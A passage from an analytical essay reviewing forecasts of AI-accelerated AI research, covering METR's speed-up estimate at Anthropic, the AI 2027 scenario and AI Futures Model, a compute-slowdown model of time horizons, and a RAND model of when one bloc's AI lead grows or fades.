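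A faster pace also doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. The feedback amplifies itself only when this number is above 1. Progress can still be rapid below 1 for other reasons, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Anthropic's staff and chips were not held fixed while METR measured the speed-up, so 1.9 is not an estimate of the reproduction number.

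METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The website Globaia reports that METR itself says the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

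## Forecasting dates from a leading company's chips

To turn a doubling in the speed of Anthropic's progress into a date, a forecaster also needs a target and a forecast of what the developer will put into research, above all its chips. Two recent models make such forecasts for a single leading company. The AI Futures Project assumes that AI researchers can partly make up for scarce chips, while Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that they can't.

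### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the AI Futures Project's best-known work, is a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence by that December. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give the estimates behind this nine-month gap in *Takeoff Forecast*. They assume that training compute stops growing once the superhuman coder is built, so all further progress has to come from software.

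The table lists their milestones. The progress multiplier is the speed at which software improves with AI's help, divided by the speed at which it would improve with human researchers alone.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best engineer's coding work, faster and in many copies | 5 | 4 years (with a 15% chance of no time at all) |
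| Superhuman AI researcher | The best researcher's whole job, faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best person | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best person | 2,000 | – |

People alone would need about 118 years for the three steps. The first step, which is four years of work, would take almost ten months at a multiplier of 5 and two months at 25. If the multiplier rises by equal proportions during each step, the three steps take roughly 5, 3.6 and 2 months, a little over ten months in total. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, which draws the inputs at random, gives a median of about a year and puts superintelligence in April 2028.

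Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast. The first multiplier, for research as a whole, is only 5 because research teams would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next.

The inputs are mostly judgement. The 80% range for how long the last step would take humans alone runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The 80% range for the date of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In an aggregate of four forecasts from the company FutureSearch, the first step takes 0.55 years, almost twice Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3.

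The scenario is also faster than its writers' central forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but that their medians were somewhat later. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing.

### How *AI 2027* shares out the chips

In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its leading company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government responds by pooling resources, which gives DeepCent almost half of the country's compute, or about 6% of the world's. OpenBrain has about 20%, more than three times as much.

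This division largely determines who leads. DeepCent can't catch up through its own research, so China steals one of OpenBrain's models early in 2027. The theft closes most of the software gap but not the chip gap. With Forethought's median inputs, a developer with 3.3 times as many chips makes progress about twice as fast from the same starting point, so OpenBrain would begin to pull away again. In one of the scenario's two endings, the American government transfers other companies' chips to OpenBrain, raising its share to about half of the world's compute.

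The AI Futures Project checked these assumptions in August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) still considered 12% a reasonable estimate for China and put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about seven months. They had seen no sign that China had merged its AI projects, as it does in the scenario. Kokotajlo had written in December 2025 that he didn't expect any company to lead by as much as OpenBrain. If several American companies are close together, a forecast based on the leader's chips can give the right date even if a different company gets there first.

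### METR's time horizon and a disputed curve

To forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive, the AI Futures Project relied heavily on METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve to its success rate. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the AI will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, not to how long the AI can work, and the AI may finish such a task in minutes.

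METR's figures rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and said its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

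The measurement has reached its limit because METR has too few long tasks. To find the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the AI often fails. Longer tasks are expensive because METR has to design them and pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

A single horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it is a third to a half as long as on METR's. An AI with a METR horizon of 16 hours would then have a horizon of about 320 hours (eight working weeks) on the easy-to-check tasks, but only five to eight hours on ordinary work at an AI company.

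The 2025 forecast estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive by extending the horizon's growth until it reached the level expected of such a coder. In some simulations, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. The blogger titotal objected that year that this curve largely determines the forecast date. If the first doubling takes five months, all later doublings together take less than another 45 months, however many there are. A much shorter starting horizon would therefore hardly delay the superhuman coder, and the existing data could not establish that growth follows such a curve.

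The forecasters argue for the accelerating curve because they expect AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. The horizon would then be infinite, which steady exponential growth can never reach. This is a reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it doesn't show when it would start. With median inputs, the superhuman coder in the 2025 model arrived in January 2027 on the accelerating curve and 20 months later, in September 2028, on the exponential one.

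The AI Futures Project kept an accelerating curve as its central assumption but rebuilt the rest of the forecast. With Lifland's median inputs, the new model of December 2025 put the superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the accelerating version of the old one. The forecasters divided the delay roughly as follows:

- **Weaker help from AI before the superhuman coder: two years.** The old model had assumed that AI which doubled research productivity would double the pace of software progress permanently. The new one includes diminishing returns. The old code also contained an error that made early AI too helpful.
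- **Slower growth in the leader's compute and staff: one year.**
- **Compute for experiments, which the old model had left out: one year.**
- **Other inputs, mainly for the growth of the time horizon: one year.**

Chips therefore account for a large part of the change. The old model treated research labour as the only input to software progress, so it could not represent fast AI coders having to wait for experiments.

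### How the AI Futures Model works

The new model follows one leading developer through three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, which could replace the developer's entire coding staff. The second ends with the superhuman AI researcher, defined here as an AI whose research judgement matches the best human researcher's at the developer. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers, and progress slows only as the AI approaches the limits of intelligence.

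The forecasters call this judgement "research taste". It covers choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Taste, coding labour and chips combine in a loop:

1. Human coders and AI agents together provide coding labour.
2. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments the developer can carry out.
3. Research taste determines how much the developer gains from each experiment.
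4. The resulting research effort makes software more efficient, but each further gain takes more effort.
5. More efficient software raises effective compute, which brings better coding and better taste, and the loop starts again.

With more chips, a developer can run more experiments, train larger models and run more AI coders. The forecasters use a projection of the leading company's compute, which grows more slowly in later years as chip production, investment and energy become harder to expand.

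In this model, when chips are scarce, faster coding soon stops helping because the coders run out of compute for experiments, while better taste still helps because the developer learns more from the experiments it can run. The AI Futures Project considers taste a more natural measure of better AI than extra researchers, the measure Davidson and Houlden use, and expects taste to drive a software intelligence explosion if one happens.

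The forecasters test for such an explosion by holding compute and coding ability fixed and comparing how long successive doublings of AI's contribution to research take. In the 2025 takeoff forecast, which did not separate coding from taste, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, with only taste improving, each takes 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling takes 60 days, ten doublings take about six months at the old ratio and more than four years at the new one.

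Doublings still get faster in 38% of the new simulations, and in 17% the ratio is at least as aggressive as in 2025. In the other runs, AI can still reach superintelligence but may need more chips. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

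### The forecasts of 2026

In April 2026 both forecasters moved their dates earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had thought that METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

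That reduction alone brings the date forward by one and a half doublings, or about six months, with no change in METR's measurements. In August the AI Futures Project acknowledged that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite horizon does. It added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

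The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The Automated Coder would then arrive in about May 2028. In the table, one estimate changes at a time.

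| Assumption changed | Time from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Uplift in August 2026 was only 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.6 months | 15 months | November 2027 |

The present uplift and its doubling time therefore matter more than the target, but they are hard to measure. An uplift of 1.2 is the top of the range METR found in a study it thought was biased downwards, while Anthropic's staff reported a gain of 4 in April. The faster doubling time comes from the growth in gains reported in such staff surveys, and would still be right if staff exaggerated the gain by a constant proportion.

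All three methods gave similar dates. This agreement only modestly supports the forecast, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model. The August version also included the time needed to retrain models with new algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. A commenter on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not moved closer together, even though Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was now less than two and a half years away.

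In November the forecasters made a much larger change, mostly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

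In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, previously gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group estimates that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

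Their methods give a range of dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

- Extending the recent improvement in research taste at a constant pace gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's own figures for the share of research that AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 gives a median of February 2027. The date is later if the runs must also match an estimated speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

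The February date deserves the least trust because the observed speed-up was very unlikely under the model, so this method keeps only the model's most extreme runs. Those runs may predict the future accurately, or the model may be wrong in a way that no choice of inputs can correct. Lifland and colleagues list both changed inputs and changes to the model among their possible explanations, but reach no firm conclusion.

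The simpler extrapolations avoid this problem, but they depend heavily on one company and on about a year of fast progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reports that much of it could be interpreted in several ways. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) extrapolates to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but she calls this extrapolation naive. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

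*Quickly, There's No Time*, a reply on thezvi's blog, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on Ramez Naam's website, raises a more basic objection, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, where tasks are messier than METR's. At 80% reliability, OpenAI's horizon on its own work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. OpenAI's data don't cover Anthropic's unreleased models, so both findings could be correct. But even with faster gains on benchmarks, a superhuman researcher may arrive later than the extrapolations suggest.

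### What happens if compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker ask what happens to the time horizon if AI companies can't keep increasing their compute at the past rate. (Parker Whitfill also estimated σ with Wu.) Their model has four main quantities:

- Y is METR's 50% time horizon.
- C is training compute.
- E is experiment compute.
- A is the algorithmic multiplier, which converts training compute into effective compute.

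The horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The second equation resembles those of Forethought and of Whitfill and Wu, but it omits research labour, so running more AI researchers adds nothing without more compute for experiments. The paper states that this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion.

In the second equation, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If A grows too fast, A^β rises faster than E^λ and A's growth slows, and if A grows too slowly, its growth speeds up. The growth rate of A therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. While compute is growing quickly, half of this adjustment takes only months.

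Next, let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Better algorithms have the same effect as more training compute, so

growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A).

Finally, if training and experiment compute both grow at the same rate as total R&D compute, then

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute.

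The horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. This implies that γ was constant too, since λ/β is fixed. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

To estimate OpenAI's compute, Whitfill and colleagues first estimated its R&D spending from 2018 to 2025, using its American tax filings and data from Epoch AI. They left out the cost of serving customers and converted dollars into FLOP, partly by guessing which chips OpenAI had used and how intensively. On a logarithmic scale, OpenAI's compute and the horizons of its models both follow nearly straight lines with about the same slope.

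These straight lines can't establish that compute was the cause, because any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years have growth rates in a constant ratio. The causal claim comes from the assumption that compute is the only input to research. Whitfill and colleagues also tested whether γ is constant within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in training compute. A constant γ fits 30 data points fairly well, although the gains seem to flatten at the top. They note that this test can't distinguish their model from others with a constant γ.

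The forecast uses press reports of OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030 and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029 to 2030 rate. Compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. As a result, the horizon at 50% reliability reaches one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, it reaches one month seven years later than on the old trend. If the flattening in the test is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

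A simplified example shows why slower compute growth delays harder targets more. Suppose the 50% horizon is 2.5 hours and doubles every seven months, and the 80% horizon is always a quarter as long. After 28 months, the growth rate of compute halves, so each further doubling takes 14 months. A month of work is 160 hours.

| Target | Growth continues | Growth halves after 28 months | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
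| One month at 50% reliability | 42 months | 56 months | 14 months |
| One month at 80% reliability | 56 months | 84 months | 28 months |
| One year at 50% reliability | 67 months | 106 months | 39 months |

In all three rows, the first four doublings happen before the slowdown. The first target requires only two more doublings, each taking seven months longer than before. The other two targets require four and almost six more. By the same reasoning, a company that makes most of its progress before chips become scarce loses little time.

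### Whether AI researchers can make up for missing chips

If chip growth slows, growth in the horizon slows in proportion in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, however good AI researchers become. In the AI Futures Model, the developer also has fewer experiments, smaller training runs and fewer AI coders than it otherwise would, but better research taste can make up for some of the loss. Taste makes up for all of it only in the simulations where taste alone produces acceleration, which were a minority in December 2025.

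In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues considered adding human labour. If compute growth halves while OpenAI's staff continues to grow 1.6-fold a year, growth in the horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The calculation gives labour two thirds of the weight in research, whereas Ho and Whitfill gave about that share to compute. Swapping the weights would bring the fall even closer to 50%. But the calculation is of little use for modelling a takeoff, because AI labour can grow far faster than 1.6-fold a year.

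The compute-only model is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Suppose that training and experiment compute used to grow at the same rate, and that benchmark scores rise in proportion to the combined growth of training compute and algorithms. With λ/β at 0.95, the value Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI, a 1.9-fold acceleration would require experiment compute to grow at 2.85 times its old rate. If it had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to grow about 50-fold a year. Anthropic might have moved some chips from other uses to experiments, but it could hardly have done so on that scale for long.

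AI labour is the more likely explanation, though a year of faster progress could still be the one-off gain that a σ below 1 allows. The AI Futures Project also expects gains from coding to run out, so its early dates depend on research taste. Its August update mentions preliminary, unpublished results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks that could be checked, but much frontier research can't be checked quickly.

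With Whitfill and colleagues' estimates of 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, the horizon rises roughly as R&D compute to the power 0.9. If two developers' compute grows at the same rate but one always has twice as much, its horizon is about 1.85 times as long, which is a lead of about six months when horizons double every seven months. If compute growth halves for both, the ratio stays the same but the lead grows to about a year. A chip shortage that affects everyone equally would therefore lengthen the leader's lead, as long as the follower can't copy its methods.

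In the AI Futures Model, a developer with fewer chips could overcome such a lead if its AI had much better research taste. But research taste improves with effective compute, so the developer with more chips would normally also have the AI with better taste. The smaller developer would need a better training method or the leader's training method.

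## RAND's model of a leader and a follower

Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), published by RAND, models the gaps between two rival blocs of countries to work out when an early lead in AI fades and when it grows. The model includes rivals copying the leader's methods and the leader using its extra income to widen its lead, both of which a forecast based on one company's chips leaves out. Sytsma builds on two earlier arguments that a leader could pull away from everyone else even if AI improves gradually.

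### Two arguments for a lasting lead

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution but progress 10 to 100 times as fast. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. A lead of three years (at 10 times the speed) or about four months (at 100 times) could therefore be worth as much as those 30 years. He puts the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way at 30% or more.

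In Kokotajlo's simple model, a project can use every public discovery as well as its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most to build on and gets further ahead, even if the rest of the world makes more discoveries in total. Kokotajlo later found that he had mistakenly measured the lead in discoveries, although his argument depended on the lead in years. If everyone makes discoveries ten times as fast, a one-year lead requires ten times as many secrets. When most discoveries are public, faster progress therefore shortens the leader's lead in time.

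Davidson looks at economic growth instead in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, growth may become faster than exponential, and a larger economy then grows at a higher rate than a smaller one. Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y is output, Y₀ is its starting level, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose two blocs that don't trade with each other start with 60% and 40% of world output. When the larger bloc has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown 2.5-fold, and the larger bloc's share is 86%. When the larger bloc has grown 100-fold, its share is 98%.

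With trade, the outcome depends on the size of the trading bloc. If the United States has 25% of world output and all other countries trade with one another, they will outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or alliance needs more than half of world output at the start. The United States and its allies together already have that much. The United States might also pass half alone, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. Breaking off trade would be expensive because no country makes everything it needs, but if growth is fast enough, the leader could recover the loss within weeks.

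The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that other countries could copy American technology. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. It might, for example, teach German workers to build better robots in German factories, and Germany would then have the robots and the knowledge. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Davidson thinks the most likely route is an American-led alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

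In a comment on *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the essay's version on the forum LessWrong, a reader argues that copying will get much harder once AI does the research, because no person would know the important secrets and a company made up of AI systems in a data centre would have no place for a human spy. This argument doesn't rule out copying before the leader has automated its research.

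### Technology, deployment and hardware

Sytsma is looking for what he calls a decisive economic advantage, in which an early lead reinforces itself until no realistic policy would let the follower restore the balance in time. It is an advantage in resources, and doesn't mean the leader could or would take control of the world.

His model has a technology gap q (how good each bloc's AI is), a deployment gap d (how much work it does in the economy), a hardware gap h and an income gap y. When capital adjusts slowly, it also has a capital gap k, for ordinary machines and buildings. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

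In different letters from Sytsma's, and with a prime for the change per year, the main equations are

q′ = s_q − f_q × q + m × (d or h, whichever is smaller)

d′ = s_d − f_d × d + n × q − b × (d − h, if this is positive)

h′ = s_h − f_h × h + j × y

| Coefficient | What it does | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| s_q, s_d, s_h | Give the leader a temporary head start | 0 to 1 |
| f_q | Makes the technology gap fade as the follower copies; if negative, the gap feeds itself | −0.50 to 0.30 |
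| f_d | Makes the deployment gap fade as the follower adopts AI | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| f_h | Makes the hardware gap fade as the follower builds capacity | 0.10 to 0.37 |
| m | Turns wider use of AI into better AI, through experience and data | 0 to 1 |
| n | Turns better AI into wider use | 0 to 1 |
| b | Slows deployment that runs ahead of hardware | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| j | Turns higher income into more hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

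Sytsma bases the range for f_d on how fast smartphones spread, and the range for f_h on how long chip factories and data centres take to build. He has no historical evidence for m and n, so he gives them ranges from no effect to a very strong one.

Income depends on capital and on productivity, with capital's share set at 30%:

y = 0.3 × k + 0.7 × (q + d).

If hardware is scarce, h replaces d in this formula. Sytsma distinguishes four cases, based on whether capital adjusts quickly or slowly and whether hardware limits deployment.

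With fast capital, investors finance new machines as soon as better AI makes them worthwhile, so a bloc with twice the productivity has twice the income. With slow capital, the same bloc has only 1.6 times the income at first. If a tenth of its machinery wears out each year, the bloc takes about ten years to close half of the remaining gap to twice the income.

Hardware limits deployment when d is larger than h, that is, when the leader's advantage in using AI exceeds its advantage in hardware. Because this condition compares the two blocs, it does not capture a chip shortage that affects both equally.

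### When a lead fades

Suppose that hardware is plentiful, the head start is over, and f_q and f_d are both positive. Whether the lead fades then depends on how technology and deployment support each other:

1. The technology gap stays constant when copying removes as much as deployment adds, so f_q × q = m × d. A deployment gap of d can therefore support a technology gap of (m/f_q) × d.
2. By the same reasoning, a technology gap of q can support a deployment gap of (n/f_d) × q.
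3. Going once round the loop multiplies the deployment gap by (m × n) / (f_q × f_d).

The lead fades if this multiplier is below 1, which happens when f_q × f_d is greater than m × n. If f_q × f_d is smaller than m × n, the lead grows.

For example, if f_q is 0.3 and f_d is 0.2, their product is 0.06. The lead then fades if m × n is 0.05 and grows if it is 0.08. Sytsma's stability analysis gives the same answer in matrix form, where a lead fades if f_q + f_d and f_q × f_d − m × n are both positive. The sum is 0.5 in both examples, but the difference is 0.01 in the first and −0.02 in the second.

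Both changes are slow. In the fading example, the gap eventually halves about every 33 years. In the growing example, it doubles about every 19 years. Because the gap is a logarithm, this means a twofold lead becomes fourfold in 19 years. A twofold income lead growing at this pace would take about 50 years to become 100-fold. Sytsma would count this growing lead as a decisive economic advantage, although a follower might see little change for a decade.

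When hardware is scarce, the leader can deploy more AI only by getting more hardware, so growth in its lead depends on reinvested income instead of n. Because income rises with both q and h, the condition for a growing lead is j × (f_q + m) > f_q × f_h. The table gives the conditions for all four cases, assuming f_q is positive.

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | The lead grows if m × n > f_q × f_d | The lead grows if j × (f_q + m) > f_q × f_h |
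| Slow capital | Same condition, but income follows later | Same condition, but income follows later |

Sytsma lists several conditions for slow capital and scarce hardware, but when f_q is positive they reduce to the condition in the table. Slow investment therefore gives the follower more time but can't make a growing lead fade.

### Lasting leads without self-improving AI

In these examples, better AI does not directly speed up AI research, and copying constantly wears away the technology gap. The lead can still grow through two loops. In the deployment loop, wider use gives the leader experience that improves its AI, and better AI leads to wider use. In the reinvestment loop, the leader spends its extra income on hardware, deploys more AI, learns more from it and earns still more.

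A hardware shortage can stop the deployment loop from increasing the lead. In the growing example, with m = 0.4, n = 0.2 and f_h = 0.2, the leader's hardware gap would settle at about 92% of its deployment gap even at j = 0.1, the top of the range for reinvestment. Hardware would therefore become scarce, but the lead would still grow because j × (f_q + m) is 0.07, which is greater than f_q × f_h, at 0.06. At j = 0.05, j × (f_q + m) is only 0.035, so the leader reinvests too little to keep its lead, which would have grown with unlimited chips.

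Sytsma also constructs a scenario with much stronger loops. All three gaps fade at 0.2 a year and AI is only as productive as a person, but m and n are both 0.9 and j is 0.1. Over 20 years, the income gap grows about as large as in his intelligence explosion scenario. In the model, then, a gap that large doesn't require self-improving AI, but an m of 0.9 is extreme. A bloc that used twice as much AI as its rival would improve its relative technology by 87% a year from experience alone, before any copying.

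### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years. He drew each coefficient independently from a range in which every value was equally likely. He split the runs equally between fast and slow capital and among head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, after which the leader's initial advantages fade.

The lead fades in 21% of the runs, grows but stays below a 100-fold difference in income in 28%, and reaches that difference in 51% (2,024 runs). To reach a 100-fold difference in 20 years, the leader's economy has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. In the 28% of runs that fall short, the leader's income after 20 years is on average only about 30% higher than the follower's, a small lead to call "decisive."

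| Length of head start | Runs that reach a 100-fold gap, fast capital | Runs that reach a 100-fold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start makes a very large gap more likely but barely changes how often the lead fades, which happens in 20% to 24% of runs in every group. This is because the coefficients in the equations determine whether a gap grows, while the size of the initial lead affects only how large the gap becomes.

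Of the 2,024 runs with a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a negative f_q, meaning the technology gap was self-reinforcing. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion. The reinvestment loop drove 80 of the other 82 runs, and the deployment loop drove only two. Most leads that begin with the deployment loop reach a hardware limit before they become extreme.

The runs with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach the 100-fold gap, and the others generally took longer. Sytsma suggests that how fast a gap opens could therefore help a follower work out its cause.

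The 96% partly reflects the range that Sytsma chose for f_q. About five eighths of that range is negative, so roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a self-reinforcing technology gap from the start. About 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold difference in income, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500. An extreme income gap is far more likely when the technology gap is self-reinforcing, but the share of all runs that reach one depends on the assumed probability of self-reinforcement. If that probability were 10% instead of 62.5%, and the two rates stayed the same, only about 13% of the runs would reach a 100-fold gap.

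The lead grew in about 3,160 runs altogether. By the same arithmetic, it grew in roughly 660 of the 1,500 runs without self-reinforcing technology, or about 44%. This is a better measure of how often a lead lasts without self-improving AI, though in these runs the lead rarely became extreme within 20 years.

The lower limit for f_q also has a weak basis. Sytsma derives it from Eth and Davidson's work on automated AI research. If software efficiency doubles every six months, its natural logarithm grows by 1.4 a year. He assumes that automation makes this growth four times as fast, which adds 3 × 1.4 a year. He also assumes that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap and that a quarter of the extra speed remains after copying. The result is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 = 0.53 a year, which he rounds to 0.5.

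That figure is the amount by which the gap would widen each year if only the leader had automated its research. But the equation multiplies it by the existing gap. In the equation, the gap widens more than twice as fast as the calculation implies when the leader's technology is ten times as good as the follower's, and more than four times as fast when it is 100 times as good. When the leader's technology is less than about 2.7 times as good, the equation understates the speed.

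In the simple equation for two teams, a negative f_q corresponds to a feedback exponent φ above 1, so how often f_q should be negative depends on the same disputed question as whether a software intelligence explosion would occur. A negative f_q doesn't by itself mean a longer lead in months.

### Can the follower intervene?

Sytsma reran the simulations that had reached a 100-fold gap, with the follower intervening as soon as the leader's income was five times its own. He tested two policy packages, each at three strengths. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and other supplies, which slows both its research and its hardware growth. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

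The table shows how often each package prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years.

| Intervention | Runs with self-reinforcing technology | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 67% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

When strong denial fails to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delays the gap by an average of 1.3 years in runs with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years in the others. The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs.

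The earlier example with scarce hardware and j = 0.1 shows why denial works better. Medium denial reduces m and j by a fifth, raises f_q by 0.04 and f_h by 0.02, and tightens the hardware bottleneck. Medium containment reduces m by a tenth and n by a fifth, and raises f_d by 0.02.

| | Strength of the reinvestment loop, j × (f_q + m) | Strength of the fading, f_q × f_h | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
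| No intervention | 0.070 | 0.060 | The lead grows |
| Medium containment | 0.066 | 0.060 | The lead grows |
| Medium denial | 0.053 | 0.075 | The lead fades |

Two of containment's three changes affect n and f_d, which don't matter when the leader is short of hardware.

The interventions do poorly against self-reinforcing technology largely because they are small. Even strong denial raises f_q by only 0.06, while f_q can be as low as −0.5. Strong denial can therefore stop the technology gap from reinforcing itself for only about one in eight of the self-reinforcing values that Sytsma draws, and even then the other loops could keep the lead growing. A more drastic policy, such as stealing the leader's models or agreeing on a pause, might work better, but he does not test one.

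Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this best for self-reinforcing technology, where early, strong denial by the follower prevents a 100-fold gap in about 25% of runs. Without self-reinforcing technology, strong denial works about equally well at any of the earlier moments he tested. Strength matters more in those runs, since strong denial at a fivefold income gap succeeds three times as often as weak denial.

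It is also unclear how a follower could carry out denial. The package resembles American controls on chip exports to China, but there a leader is restricting a follower. A follower could do the same only if the leader depended on something the follower supplied, such as essential materials or machinery. Both packages hold the leader back, and Sytsma doesn't test a follower that invests more in its own chips instead.

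### Testing the assumptions

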